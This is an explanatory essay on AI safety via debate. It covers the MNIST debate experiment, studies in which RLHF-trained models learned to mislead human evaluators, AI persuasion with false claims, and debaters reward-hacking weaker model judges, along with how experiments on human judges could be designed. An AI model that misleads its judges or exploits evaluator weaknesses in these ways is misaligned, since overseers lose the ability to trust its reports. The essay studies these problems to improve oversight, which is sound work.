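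Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that a weak point is open to attack only if the debater overstates it. Alice would say that each symptom doubles the odds, and Bob could win only by showing that it doesn't. The judge then needs some understanding of how evidence combines. If all three symptoms have the same harmless cause, they aren't independent, and counting them separately exaggerates the case. A judge who doesn't understand independence can't tell whether Bob's objection on that ground is decisive or trivial. Irving and colleagues note that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that such debates need to be tested experimentally before anyone can be confident in them.

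For questions with many lines of evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the parts combine by something as simple as addition, as they do when the debaters count primes. The researchers are unsure whether it works for historical or moral judgements, where the importance of one consideration can depend on all the others.

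### Debate as an amplifier

Irving and Askell describe debate as amplifying the judge's strengths and weaknesses. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once someone reveals the bias could end up with unbiased debates. A judge who can check facts but doesn't know where to look could rely on an honest debater to find the important ones. But if a judge welcomes statements that reinforce an ethical bias, the debaters would compete to supply them, and the debates could be more biased than the judge's unaided opinion.

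Self-play could turn a small difference between two judges into a large difference between the systems they train. If a judge favours honesty over the best lie 55% of the time, each round of training pushes the systems slightly towards honesty, and these pushes accumulate until the systems are nearly always honest. If the judge favours honesty only 45% of the time, the same process pushes the systems towards the lie.

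Irving and Askell infer that debate would work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for judges below it. They call this model "only intuition" and give two ways it could be wrong. The region between clear success and clear failure could be very large, or the threshold could vary so much from question to question that even strong judges fall below it on many of them.

These doubts matter because the formula gives a sharp threshold, at one half, only for a single question. A single threshold of ability would exist only if an improving judge crossed one half on nearly all questions at about the same time. If the judge crossed it at different times for different questions, a developer would get a system that is honest on some topics and misleading on others, and a user who asked it something new might not be able to tell which kind of answer they had received.

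This would do less damage if debaters could win by admitting that a question is too hard to settle. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In the holiday example, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. Irving and colleagues consider an honest admission of ignorance acceptable, whereas successful lies "could be disastrous".

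The remedy also depends on the judge being able to tell justified ignorance from evasion. A developer would notice if the systems pleaded ignorance so often that they were useless, but might not notice if a system should have admitted ignorance and its opponent couldn't convince the judge of that. A judge like Dan is a particular problem because he feels no doubt about 91 and would see no reason to reward a debater for expressing any.

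### A judge whose weaknesses could be searched

Irving and colleagues' 2018 experiment comes close to calculating the formula for a real but very simple judge. It used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that stayed fixed while the two players chose which four or six bright pixels to show it.

For each image, they ran a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded, which corresponds to the minimum over L. Both players chose their pixels with a computer search that approximated best play by trying 10,000 continuations before every move.

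| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins when the liar can change its claim | Honest wins when the liar must name its digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

A judge's unaided accuracy is a poor guide to whether the judge is above the threshold. The judge that saw only four pixels was wrong more often than right on its own, but the honest debater still won on most images. Dan is right about 99 numbers in 100 but rewards a lie every time.

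Making the liar name its digit first had a large effect. If the liar claims that a 3 is an 8, the honest player can choose pixels that count against 8. Without that commitment, the liar can switch at the end to whichever wrong digit the judge finds most plausible, so the same two or three honest pixels must rule out all nine wrong digits. The formula assumes the easier version, in which the honest debater knows which lie to answer, so debaters must state their answers at the start and lose if they abandon them.

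When the judge saw random pixels, its errors were spread fairly evenly over the digits, but in debates the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. The judge was especially easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Two players trying to win had found a systematic error that random testing hardly showed.

Irving and colleagues think the rules probably caused this weakness. Players could reveal only bright pixels, the ones with ink. The best way to refute a false claim that the digit was an 8 would be to show a dark spot where an 8 should have ink, but the rules didn't allow the honest player to do that.

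With six pixels, a lie still won on about 11% of the images, so training a system to win against this judge would reward it for lying about those images. The researchers could identify them because they had labels for every image and a judge they could run millions of times. They would have neither if people were judging questions whose answers nobody knows.

### When AI systems optimise for people's approval

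For human judges, researchers have mostly studied one side of the formula, in which a system learns to convince people and nobody argues back. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that such training made people's verdicts worse. A critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll has since undermined the part of their study that used long stories. The model saw so little of each story that it usually could not work out the answer, and when the critics reran the original set-up, it answered always A or always B about 98% of the time. In the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that shortened texts are common in practice and that real supervisors also lack the time to check long sources. This is a reason to study poorly informed supervisors, but it doesn't show that the result applies to training in which the model has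 the information it needs to be right.

Their experiment with computer programs gives stronger evidence. Wen and colleagues first observed that evaluators check a program by writing two or three simple tests. They then trained a model to pass the two easiest tests for each problem, and asked ten students experienced in programming to judge its work. Training raised the share of wrong verdicts from 31.3% to 45.7%. The students accepted 47.9% of faulty programs, up from 29.6%, and nine of the ten did worse than before. They spent slightly longer on each program, 558 seconds against 540, so they hadn't become careless.

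Training had adapted the model's programs to the way students checked them. Its faulty programs could now pass every test a student wrote, whereas those from the original model usually failed the first one. They also had fewer separate parts and more tangled logic, so students found them harder to read and relied more on their tests.

Faults in the set-up may account for some of this. The training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited the length of the programs, and that limit could itself have encouraged dense code. But the critics write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect on the programming task, and they didn't rerun that experiment. With only ten evaluators, the size of the effect is uncertain.

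A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), avoids these problems. The researchers had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with AI models about political issues. They trained a second model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. The AI then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This shifted opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points with openly available models, but by an average of only 0.6 points with commercial models.

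The most persuasive instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But the training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. People responded to the amount of apparent evidence and didn't reliably notice how much of it was false. Political opinions have no agreed right answers, so the study can't show how often people reached a wrong verdict.

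These methods matter here because debate would also train against a model that predicts human verdicts. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) gives some evidence that what works on a simulated audience works on people. After a language model was trained on feedback from simulated customers, people preferred its product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. The comparison measured which description made people more likely to buy, not whether the descriptions misled them.

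*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI persuades people of true and false beliefs. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI model argued either for it or against it. Another AI model fact-checked the theories and rated about nine in ten of them false. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people and a model without its usual safeguards, arguments for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguments against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference in size between the two effects could have been due to chance.

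The truth had one advantage that can't be seen in the averages. Arguments against the theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguments for it moved only 7% that far. A debate judge gives a verdict rather than a rating, so large changes of mind may matter more than small ones. But participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for those against it), so a judge who picked the debater with the better-sounding case would tend to pick the wrong one.

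Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of arguing for the theory from 11.9 points to 4.6. The effect of arguing against it hardly changed. Most of the false side's effect therefore came from claims that an opponent could have challenged as untrue. The remaining 4.6 points came from a case in which fewer than 6% of the checkable claims were clearly false. To answer such a case, an honest debater has to show what it leaves out, and the judge has to be able to weigh evidence.

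The same experiments also tested something close to a lie followed by its best reply. After a model had argued for a theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to about 6 points below where it had started. With the standard model, it fell by 15.4 points, to about 3 points below. Most of these participants were more like Erin than Dan, at least on topics where they had been unsure at first. But the researchers had told them which side was lying, and the liar had no chance to respond. A debate judge would have to work out who was lying while both sides were still arguing.

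## Why can theory and machine learning not settle this alone?

In 2019 Irving and Askell concluded that AI safety needed social scientists. Set out in steps, their argument runs as follows.

1. Debate trains AI systems to give whatever argument the judge finds most convincing.
2. Whether the most convincing argument is also the true one depends on how the judge reasons.
3. The theorems about debate assume a judge with certain abilities. They don't show that people have them.
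4. An experiment with a machine as the judge measures that machine.
5. To learn whether debate works with human judges, somebody therefore has to study people judging debates.
6. Such studies take expertise in human behaviour and experimental design, and most AI safety researchers have a background in machine learning instead.
7. AI safety therefore needs social scientists.

The steps about theorems and machine judges come mainly from the 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues. They call debate's success an empirical question about practical AI systems and "actual human judges".

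### Does each step hold?

Debate rewards whatever convinces the judge because the verdict is the only reward. A system might still enter the training reluctant to lie. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had to allow for this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, when they assigned true and false statements about scientific developments to two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. Its developers had fine-tuned it to be truthful, so the two copies might have drifted towards the same position in different words. To prevent this, the researchers required each copy to keep to one consistent line of argument. If a system like this stayed honest even though its judge rewarded lies, the earlier training would be protecting its users and debate would have contributed nothing.

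Two people can read the same debate and pick different winners, so even a complete description of the debaters would not determine the verdict. Psychologists do not yet know enough about human reasoning to supply the missing facts about judges. Their findings on belief bias conflict even over the effect of time pressure, and Irving and Askell describe the questions that debate raises as somewhat unusual relative to existing research.

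*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) goes part of the way towards a theorem that allows for human error. It deals with a person who is deciding whether to accept one model's answer and who may carry out a check incorrectly. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person gets the check wrong. Experimenters can use such a theorem to work out what to measure and how low the error must be, but they still have to measure both rates for each application. An average error rate would not be enough in debate, because a dishonest system influences which check the person faces. If people get 5% of routine checks wrong and 60% of one unusual kind, the dishonest system will steer the debate towards the unusual kind.

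Experiments with model judges give different results for different judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming and logic problems and argue for its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was right. Adding the critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of debater and judge, by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. It had no measurable effect in the other two. Within one pairing, the gain dropped from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the instructions were simpler.

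In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked much less for themselves once a critic had spoken, and treated its disagreement as testimony to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), which adds mathematics problems, they write that debate helps when the weak judge is above a threshold of capability. Irving and Askell guessed at a similar threshold, but this result can't show whether a person is above or below it.

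Carro and colleagues found a similar difference between two model judges. Before reading a debate, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each picked the true statement about 85% of the time. Afterwards, GPT-5.2 was right 90% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 79%, although Claude Sonnet 4's drop could have been due to chance. Someone who had tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other, and would have had even less basis for a conclusion about people, who did benefit from debate in the same study.

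Experiments without people can still test other parts of the guarantee, such as whether training brings the debaters close to an equilibrium. They can also suggest what to test in people. For example, if a critic's presence makes some models check less, researchers could test whether it has the same effect on people.

This suggests that someone has to study people judging debates. One alternative to new experiments is to use existing records, such as those from courts. Irving and colleagues thought that a better understanding of when legal arguments reach the truth would help in designing debates. But court records are of limited use because courts rarely get independent confirmation of the right answer. Experiments can avoid this problem by using questions whose answers are already known.

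### One reason expired, the other didn't

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives two reasons, often together, for experimenting with people. The first is that AI systems of the time could not debate in ordinary language. According to Quanta Magazine, language models were then too weak for the researchers to try debate empirically, so they worked with conceptual arguments and a toy experiment. Irving and Askell proposed having people play the AI debaters, an idea they took from the "Wizard of Oz" technique in human-computer interaction research. In that technique, a person secretly operates what looks like a working machine, but in their version everyone would know that the debaters were people.

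The second reason is that the verdict depends on how people reason, and as Irving and Askell point out, better AI does not change that.

The weakness of AI was a reason to use human debaters, while the dependence on human reasoning is a reason to use human judges. The paper blurs this distinction when it concludes that the uncertainty about people is hard to tackle with machine learning experiments because machine learning "is primitive". Taken alone, that conclusion implies that progress in machine learning would remove the need to study people.

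Machine learning has since advanced enough for AI systems to debate in ordinary language, so human debaters are no longer needed just for that. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, AI debaters argued about little-known topics such as mirror life. Each debater made three statements of up to 100 words, and the study drew on the decisions of 507 people.

AI systems can also persuade people better than trained human debaters can, at least in writing. The preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, and rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. The researchers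 compared the change in their ratings with the change among participants who had chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in every group except the randomly recruited one. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their earlier conversations.

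| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, while the other figures pool several experiments. The debaters' improvement after coaching was small enough to be due to chance. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers recruited from a fundraising firm raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

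Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas an elite debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Most of the change in opinion faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The immediate effect is the relevant one for debate, because a judge gives a verdict as soon as the debate ends.

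The study doesn't test debate, because none of its conversations had an opponent who could expose a false claim and the political questions had no agreed right answers. But it does weaken the case for using people as stand-ins for AI debaters. Even if an honest person beats a lying person in front of a judge, an honest AI system might not beat a lying one that can make three times as many claims as a person. The honest system could make more claims too, and the study can't show which side would benefit more.

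Human stand-ins may still be informative when a protocol keeps statements short, because limits on length and speed removed the AI's advantage. But the researchers had only instructed their models to persuade by supplying information, and a system trained over many debates to win might find more effective ways to use 50 words.

Findings about human judges can go out of date even if people don't change, because the premise about judges concerns the best lie a debater can find. A judge who resists every lie that 2026 models can produce might fall for one that a later model finds. The experiments therefore have to be repeated as debaters improve.

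### Is this a problem for all human feedback?

Every method that learns from people, not just debate, depends on how well they judge. Irving and Askell write that the need for experiments applies even to asking people direct questions. It also applies to iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones for an AI system to answer. Irving and colleagues point out that amplification assumes lying is harder than *questioning* a lie. That is true only if the person is good enough at asking questions.

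The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, now treats this as a general problem. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, AISI says that human supervisors could introduce systematic error into training through prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots, and asks how to design evaluations that reduce the effect of these weaknesses.

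Debate adds to the shared problem. A system that only submits an answer benefits when the rater misjudges it, but a debater can learn to cause the misjudgment, over several statements and in competition with an opponent. Debate is also meant for questions that supervisors can't check unaided, so they have no other way to notice the error. Irving and colleagues devote a section of their paper to the worry that training AI to be convincing is dangerous. They reply that ordinary reinforcement learning can already teach systems to exploit flaws in their reward, which is true but doesn't show that debate is safe.

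In a debate, a debater who lies faces an opponent with a reason to expose the lie. This protects the judge only if the judge can tell when a rebuttal has succeeded. Rating a single answer doesn't require that skill, so studies of ordinary human feedback can't show whether people have it.

### Could a model judge replace the person?

If people are unreliable and expensive, a developer might prefer to let a model judge the debates. In the original proposal, a model trained to predict human verdicts would already judge most of them. Irving and colleagues expected that this model could be less capable than the debaters, because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. They proposed showing the same debates to the model and to people to measure how closely their verdicts matched.

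Even if such a predictor matched people perfectly, it would make all their mistakes, so any lie that wins a debate judged by people would also win one judged by the predictor. The premise about judges would remain just as uncertain.

A real predictor will also make its own mistakes. Early in training, for example, it might agree with people on 95 of every 100 debates. In most of the other five, it might trust a citation to a study that doesn't exist, which a person would have looked up. Systems trained against this predictor would get more reward for inventing citations, so they would invent more of them. Eventually half the debates might contain an invented citation, and the predictor would agree with people far less than 95% of the time. The developer would discover this only by continuing to collect human verdicts on the new debates.

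Debaters have already learned to exploit a judge in a simpler setting, according to Carro and colleagues' account of a 2026 study by Wells and others. The debaters were trained with a weaker model as the judge, and accuracy on mathematical reasoning also rose.

A developer could instead keep human error out of the judge's training by using correct answers, but only on questions where somebody knows them. The developer would then have to assume that the judge also sides with the honest debater on questions nobody can answer, even when the dishonest debater is looking for its weaknesses. The digit-recognising program in the 2018 experiment learned from correct labels, and the dishonest debater still fooled it on about 11% of images. For questions about what people value, the only correct answers to train on may be what people say after careful thought.

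A model judge therefore has to be checked against people or known answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) audited models that evaluate other models' outputs, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one test, the best model judge scored 0.753 for agreement with people, who scored 0.920 with one another. On another, the best model judge scored 0.620 and people scored 0.562. When people disagree that much, their verdicts are a poor standard for certifying a model, however high its score. The more accurate model judges changed their verdicts less often when the two answers swapped places, but they still did so sometimes.

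A model judge doesn't get tired, and a researcher can test it on millions of debates to look for weaknesses, which nobody can do with a person. But to recognise a weakness, the researcher has to know which verdicts are wrong.

Some researchers are trying to base model judges on data about how people decide. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, a project that aimed to have a first version ready by September 2026, examines whether the winner changes when the same advantage moves from one side of a debate to the other. A judge who responds only to the quality of the arguments should not care which side has the advantage. If a real judge does favor one side, a model of that judge would have to reproduce the preference. Building the model requires a dataset of human decisions, so the project still depends on studying people.

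### Who should run the experiments?

Machine learning researchers could also run the experiments themselves. The 2019 paper describes an attempt at OpenAI in which two researchers debated whether two classes of computational problems, P and BPP, are probably equal, with one of them lying. A layperson who was present but had little chance to take part picked the liar because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater never realised this.

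In a second debate, the researchers let the judge ask questions throughout, and every judge picked the honest debater. They concluded that the structure of a debate matters a great deal. But the second debate was also about a different subject, how fast quantum computers can solve a certain logic problem. The conclusion may be right, but with only one debate of each kind, nobody can tell whether the new rule or the new question made the difference. A controlled experiment would have used the same questions under both rules, with many judges randomly assigned to each. The researchers presented these as informal trials, and Irving and Askell admit that they lacked the experience outside machine learning to specify all the experiments needed.

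The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show what this training adds. People may answer the same question slightly differently the second time, so the researchers needed a control group that chatted about something else to measure how much opinions moved without persuasion. In the first two experiments, participants who had human persuaders were more likely to drop out before giving their final rating. This would have made the human persuaders look better than they were if the people who left were unusually stubborn, and worse if they were unusually open to persuasion. The researchers calculated how much these dropouts could have distorted the comparison, and the AI remained more persuasive in every case.

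Social scientists also have experience finding people with good judgement and helping people improve theirs. Irving and Askell point to the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals. Brief training in probability improved people's forecasts for a year or more. Irving and Askell hope that similar research could find or train "superjudges" for debate. They also warn that knowing a subject may be quite different from judging arguments about it well, so a developer can't assume that experts will be good judges.

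Expertise in human behaviour isn't enough either. The serious faults critics found in Wen and colleagues' study of human evaluators were in the machine learning, and a well-designed test with human participants would not have corrected them. This favours mixed teams over handing the experiments to social scientists, and Irving and Askell themselves asked for close collaboration between social scientists and machine learning researchers.

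Expertise in running experiments on people is a narrower requirement than the term "social scientists" suggests. OpenAI's announcement listed experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science, social psychology, neuroscience and law. A computational cognitive scientist who had spent years considering how social scientists could help with AI safety later argued that readers had taken this too broadly. In a post for others with the same background, the researcher wrote that the role suited people with roughly a doctorate in quantitative cognitive science or neuroscience who can run experiments on people, write programs and work with machine learning teams. The researcher estimated that such jobs came up at most twice a year. One applicant for a job of this kind at DeepMind reported that the early interviews covered coding and neural networks but not research on people.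 The researcher suggested that most social scientists who wanted to reduce risks from AI should also consider policy, operations or building up the field.

The estimate is of how many jobs existed, which can differ from how much work needs doing. Irving and Askell could not rule out that training an advanced system would require thousands or tens of thousands of people to judge debates and answer questions, and many researchers to select, train and assess them. Debate would not need that many researchers while it was still a proposal.

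Funding has since become available outside the companies. UK AISI says its alignment fund awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025, and it invites applications from fields ranging from computer science to cognitive science. Carro's team included computer scientists and members of neuroscience institutes in Buenos Aires and Paris. *The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026), in the Cognitive Science Society's annual proceedings, describes alignment as urgent and still poorly understood. The narrow reading was reasonable advice for someone seeking a job at an AI company, but these grants and collaborations give researchers other ways to study how people judge.

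## What would an experiment on judges have to show?

Irving and Askell turn the premise about judges into a question an experiment could answer: "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" A task here means the questions under debate, plus any material the debaters and the judge receive. The test is harder than it looks because, for honesty to be the winning strategy, the honest debater has to beat the best lie, not just an average one.

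### Why the debaters have to be good

In the earlier invented example of a contract, how often honesty wins depends on which debater has learned to play well.

| | Liar picks a lie at random | Liar picks the best lie |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater picks a reply at random | 59% | 35% |
| Honest debater picks the best reply | 72% | 40% |

Only the 40% figure is an answer to Irving and Askell's question. An experimenter who recruited two beginners would see the honest debater win 59% of the time and might wrongly conclude that the judge was good enough. The highest figure, 72%, comes from pairing a skilled honest debater with an unskilled liar.

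Experiments with human debaters are especially likely to produce that pairing, because people may be reluctant to lie or out of practice at it. People who know enough physics to debate it have usually spent their careers trying to say true things about it, and Irving and Askell suspect that only fields such as law, politics and philosophy train people to build a coherent but misleading story. An AI system trained to win might have neither problem, so it could still fool a judge who sees through human liars.

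The experiment therefore has two stages. First, the debaters practise against each other, and the experimenter keeps the ones who win most. Then the experimenter tests the judge with those debaters. Changing the task may mean finding or training new debaters, so every variation takes a lot of work. Even after all this practice, there may still be a better lie that nobody has found.

An experiment with a model judge shows how much the first stage matters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind kept the judge fixed and trained a stronger model to produce solutions to mathematics problems that the judge would accept. When the stronger model had no opponent, the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers less and less as training went on, so a test at the start would have overestimated the judge's accuracy.

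Adding a critic kept the verdicts accurate for much longer, but only after the researchers limited the length of its critiques. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. A test with an untrained critic could easily have missed this weakness. An experiment with human judges would be more informative if it reported how the honest side's win rate changes as the debaters improve, since a rate that stays at 65% with practice is more encouraging than one that is at 80% but falling.

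The experimenter also has to make one debater lie. In the actual game the debaters choose their own answers and may both be honest, which would not show how a judge handles a lie. Irving and colleagues therefore assign one side to be honest and the other to lie. If the honest side beats every possible liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play optimally would adopt it.

### People in place of machines

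Irving and Askell proposed debates in which people serve as both debaters and judge. Anyone with the right training can run these social science experiments without machine learning. Researchers would find out which debate rules work, then try those rules on AI debaters when the systems were ready.

Human debaters can't be more intelligent than human judges in the way that a future AI system might be. Irving and colleagues get around this by using debaters who know more than the judge. The debaters see a photograph or a Wikipedia page that the judge can't, or they are experts and the judge is a layperson. The expertise could be in science or law, but also in cricket or local customs.

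This substitution is imperfect because a debater who knows more can often end a dispute by producing the missing fact, while one who thinks better may need the judge to follow an unfamiliar kind of reasoning. Success with hidden photographs is weak evidence that people can follow such reasoning.

AI debaters can practise far more than people, but they may still be worse at arguing for things they don't believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that language models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. This weakness would help the honest side win some debates, but further training could remove it. Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters to win, so their experiment measures how people judge models that have not been trained to persuade them.

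### Choosing the questions

Irving and Askell list nine properties that a good task should have, the last two of them optional. Each guards against a particular wrong conclusion.

- The experimenter knows the true answer. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the honest side won, and agreement among judges could pass for accuracy.
- The false answer is plausible, and the judge doesn't already know the true one. In a debate about whether Paris is in France, honesty wins in front of any judge, and a hopeless judge looks competent.
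- The debaters know more than the judge. If they don't, the judge could have done as well unaided, and a debate that adds nothing says little about debate in general.
- A complete proof of the answer is too long for the debate. Suppose the question is whether a certain $2 is worth less on average than a gamble paying $1 with a 40% chance and $3 otherwise. One debater writes 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 and the matter is settled. The judge has followed a sum, and the opponent made no difference.
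- The judge can check some facts. Otherwise, as with the coin that only the debaters saw, every judge will be right half the time, and a researcher could blame the judge for a task nobody could do.
- There are no "tells", meaning signs by which people give themselves away when they lie, such as tone of voice, eye contact or a pause to think. A judge who relies on them may beat every human liar and have no defence against an AI system.
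- There are enough questions, judges and debaters. With too few, chance can look like a result.
- The task targets a known bias, if possible. Judges may do well simply because the debates never touched their weak points.
- The task resembles real uses of AI, ideally. Otherwise a good result may hold only for puzzles.

Debate works if the judge is right more than half the time and fails if the judge is right less often, so an experiment needs enough data to distinguish accuracy slightly above 50% from guessing. An experimenter needs about 780 independent verdicts to have an 80% chance of telling a judge who is right 55% of the time from one who is guessing. That number covers only one kind of question under one set of rules, and researchers want to compare many. Larger effects can be detected with fewer people. Carro and colleagues calculated that 200 participants, spread over ten groups,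 would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect.

Their study also shows one way to account for judges' prior beliefs. Each participant chose between the true and the false statement before reading the debate, and the researchers arranged for about half to start with a mistaken general view of the topic. They could then count separately how many people the debate corrected and how many it misled. Accuracy measured only after the debate would have combined these effects with what people already knew.

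*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) took its questions from detective stories. The true answer was the story's known culprit, and the false answer was the innocent suspect who received the most guilty votes, minus innocent votes, from readers. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for instance by adding jargon or padding. They did this sometimes for the side accusing the culprit and sometimes for the other side. If a tactic wins votes for whichever side uses it, it works regardless of the truth. If only the liars had used jargon, the researchers could not have separated its effect from the weakness of the liars' case.

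Several of the nine properties conflict. The answer has to be settled enough for the experimenter to know it but obscure enough for a layperson to doubt it, and each further restriction reduces the supply of questions. Few people know a subject well enough to debate it, and those who do are often poor liars. Tests of ethical bias work best with contentious questions, which are the least likely to have an agreed answer. Artificial tasks easily satisfy most of the list, but they don't resemble anything a developer would want to ask an AI system.

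Liu and colleagues had to make a trade-off of this kind. They told both debaters to stick to the facts of the story, which kept every debate tied to the same evidence but also ruled out invented facts. Their experiment can therefore show little about how people cope with a debater who makes things up. Irving and Askell suggest running many different experiments, each covering part of the list, but warn that this takes longer and might miss problems that appear only in combination.

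### Three informal trials

Irving and Askell describe three attempts of their own, none of them a formal experiment.

For the cat-or-dog game described earlier, OpenAI built a website where two people could argue about a photograph that the judge couldn't see. The debaters could also draw rectangles to show the judge where things were. In one game the photograph showed a puppy. The honest player marked a long, floppy ear, and the liar claimed that part of it was a cat's pointed ear. The honest player answered that an ear at that angle would put the head where there were only bricks. When the liar said the ear was sticking out from behind the bricks, the honest player marked the place where the bricks would then have an edge. The photograph had no edge there, and the liar resigned.

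Honest players won most of these games, but a judge can identify the honest player without judging any arguments. The judge gives each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. The honest player reads them off the photograph, while the liar has to invent a consistent animal and usually can't do it that quickly. An AI system might be able to invent one instantly. Because the trick helps the honest player, the results could mislead an experimenter who hopes honesty will win and so has no reason to be suspicious.

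The second trial was the debate about the complexity classes P and BPP, in which a layperson picked the liar after misunderstanding the question. The debaters had limited their contact with that person because they wanted to write out a complete transcript and show it to other laypeople, so that nobody could spot the liar from a hesitation. This also kept the honest debater from noticing the misunderstanding. Letting the judge ask questions solves this problem but brings back tells such as hesitation, a conflict that isn't obvious from the list of criteria.

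In the third trial, the judge could interrupt at any time. The question was how fast a quantum computer can solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a logic circuit's N inputs makes its output true. The honest debater said the time probably grows exponentially with N. The liar said Shor's algorithm, which is actually for factorising numbers, could solve it in about N² steps. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and everything else they said could be false.

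After many detours, the liar described a step that moves equal amounts of something called amplitude from one state of the computer to another. The honest debater then cited the Wikipedia sentence that in quantum physics the probabilities of all outcomes always add up to 1. Probabilities are the squares of amplitudes, so the liar's step breaks this law. For example, the squares of amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8 add up to 1, but moving 0.1 from the larger to the smaller makes both 0.7, and their squares add up to 0.98. The liar replied that the computer rescales everything after each step. The honest debater pointed out that the law must also hold before the rescaling, and the debate then reached its limit.

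Every judge picked the honest debater in a dispute about quantum algorithms that came down to something close to school arithmetic. Irving and Askell write that they don't intend the transcript as "real data", and it would be weak evidence for several reasons. The question has no proven answer, so "correct" partly meant what the debaters believed. The honest debater admitted halfway through to not having worked out the calculation in dispute, so the play was far from optimal. The first judge talked to both debaters throughout and could have picked up cues unrelated to the argument. The other judges read a transcript shaped by the first judge's questions, so their agreement is evidence about only one debate.

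### Seven questions about judges

The trials could not separate the effect of a good judge from the effect of good rules. Irving and Askell divide the problem into seven questions for social scientists.

1. How well does a randomly chosen person judge debates without training?
2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones?
3. Does someone who judges well in one subject also judge well in others?
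4. Can training make people better judges?
5. Which kinds of question, or which ways of wording them, do people judge best?
6. Can restrictions on the debaters make debates easier to judge?
7. Do people judge better together than alone?

Most of these concern what a developer could change. Social scientists usually want to know how people behave in ordinary life, so a result that depends on unusual training or hand-picked participants disappoints them. A developer, however, can train the judges, dismiss the bad ones and rewrite the instructions, and needs to know only whether the final arrangement works. A poor answer to the first question would therefore not rule out using debate.

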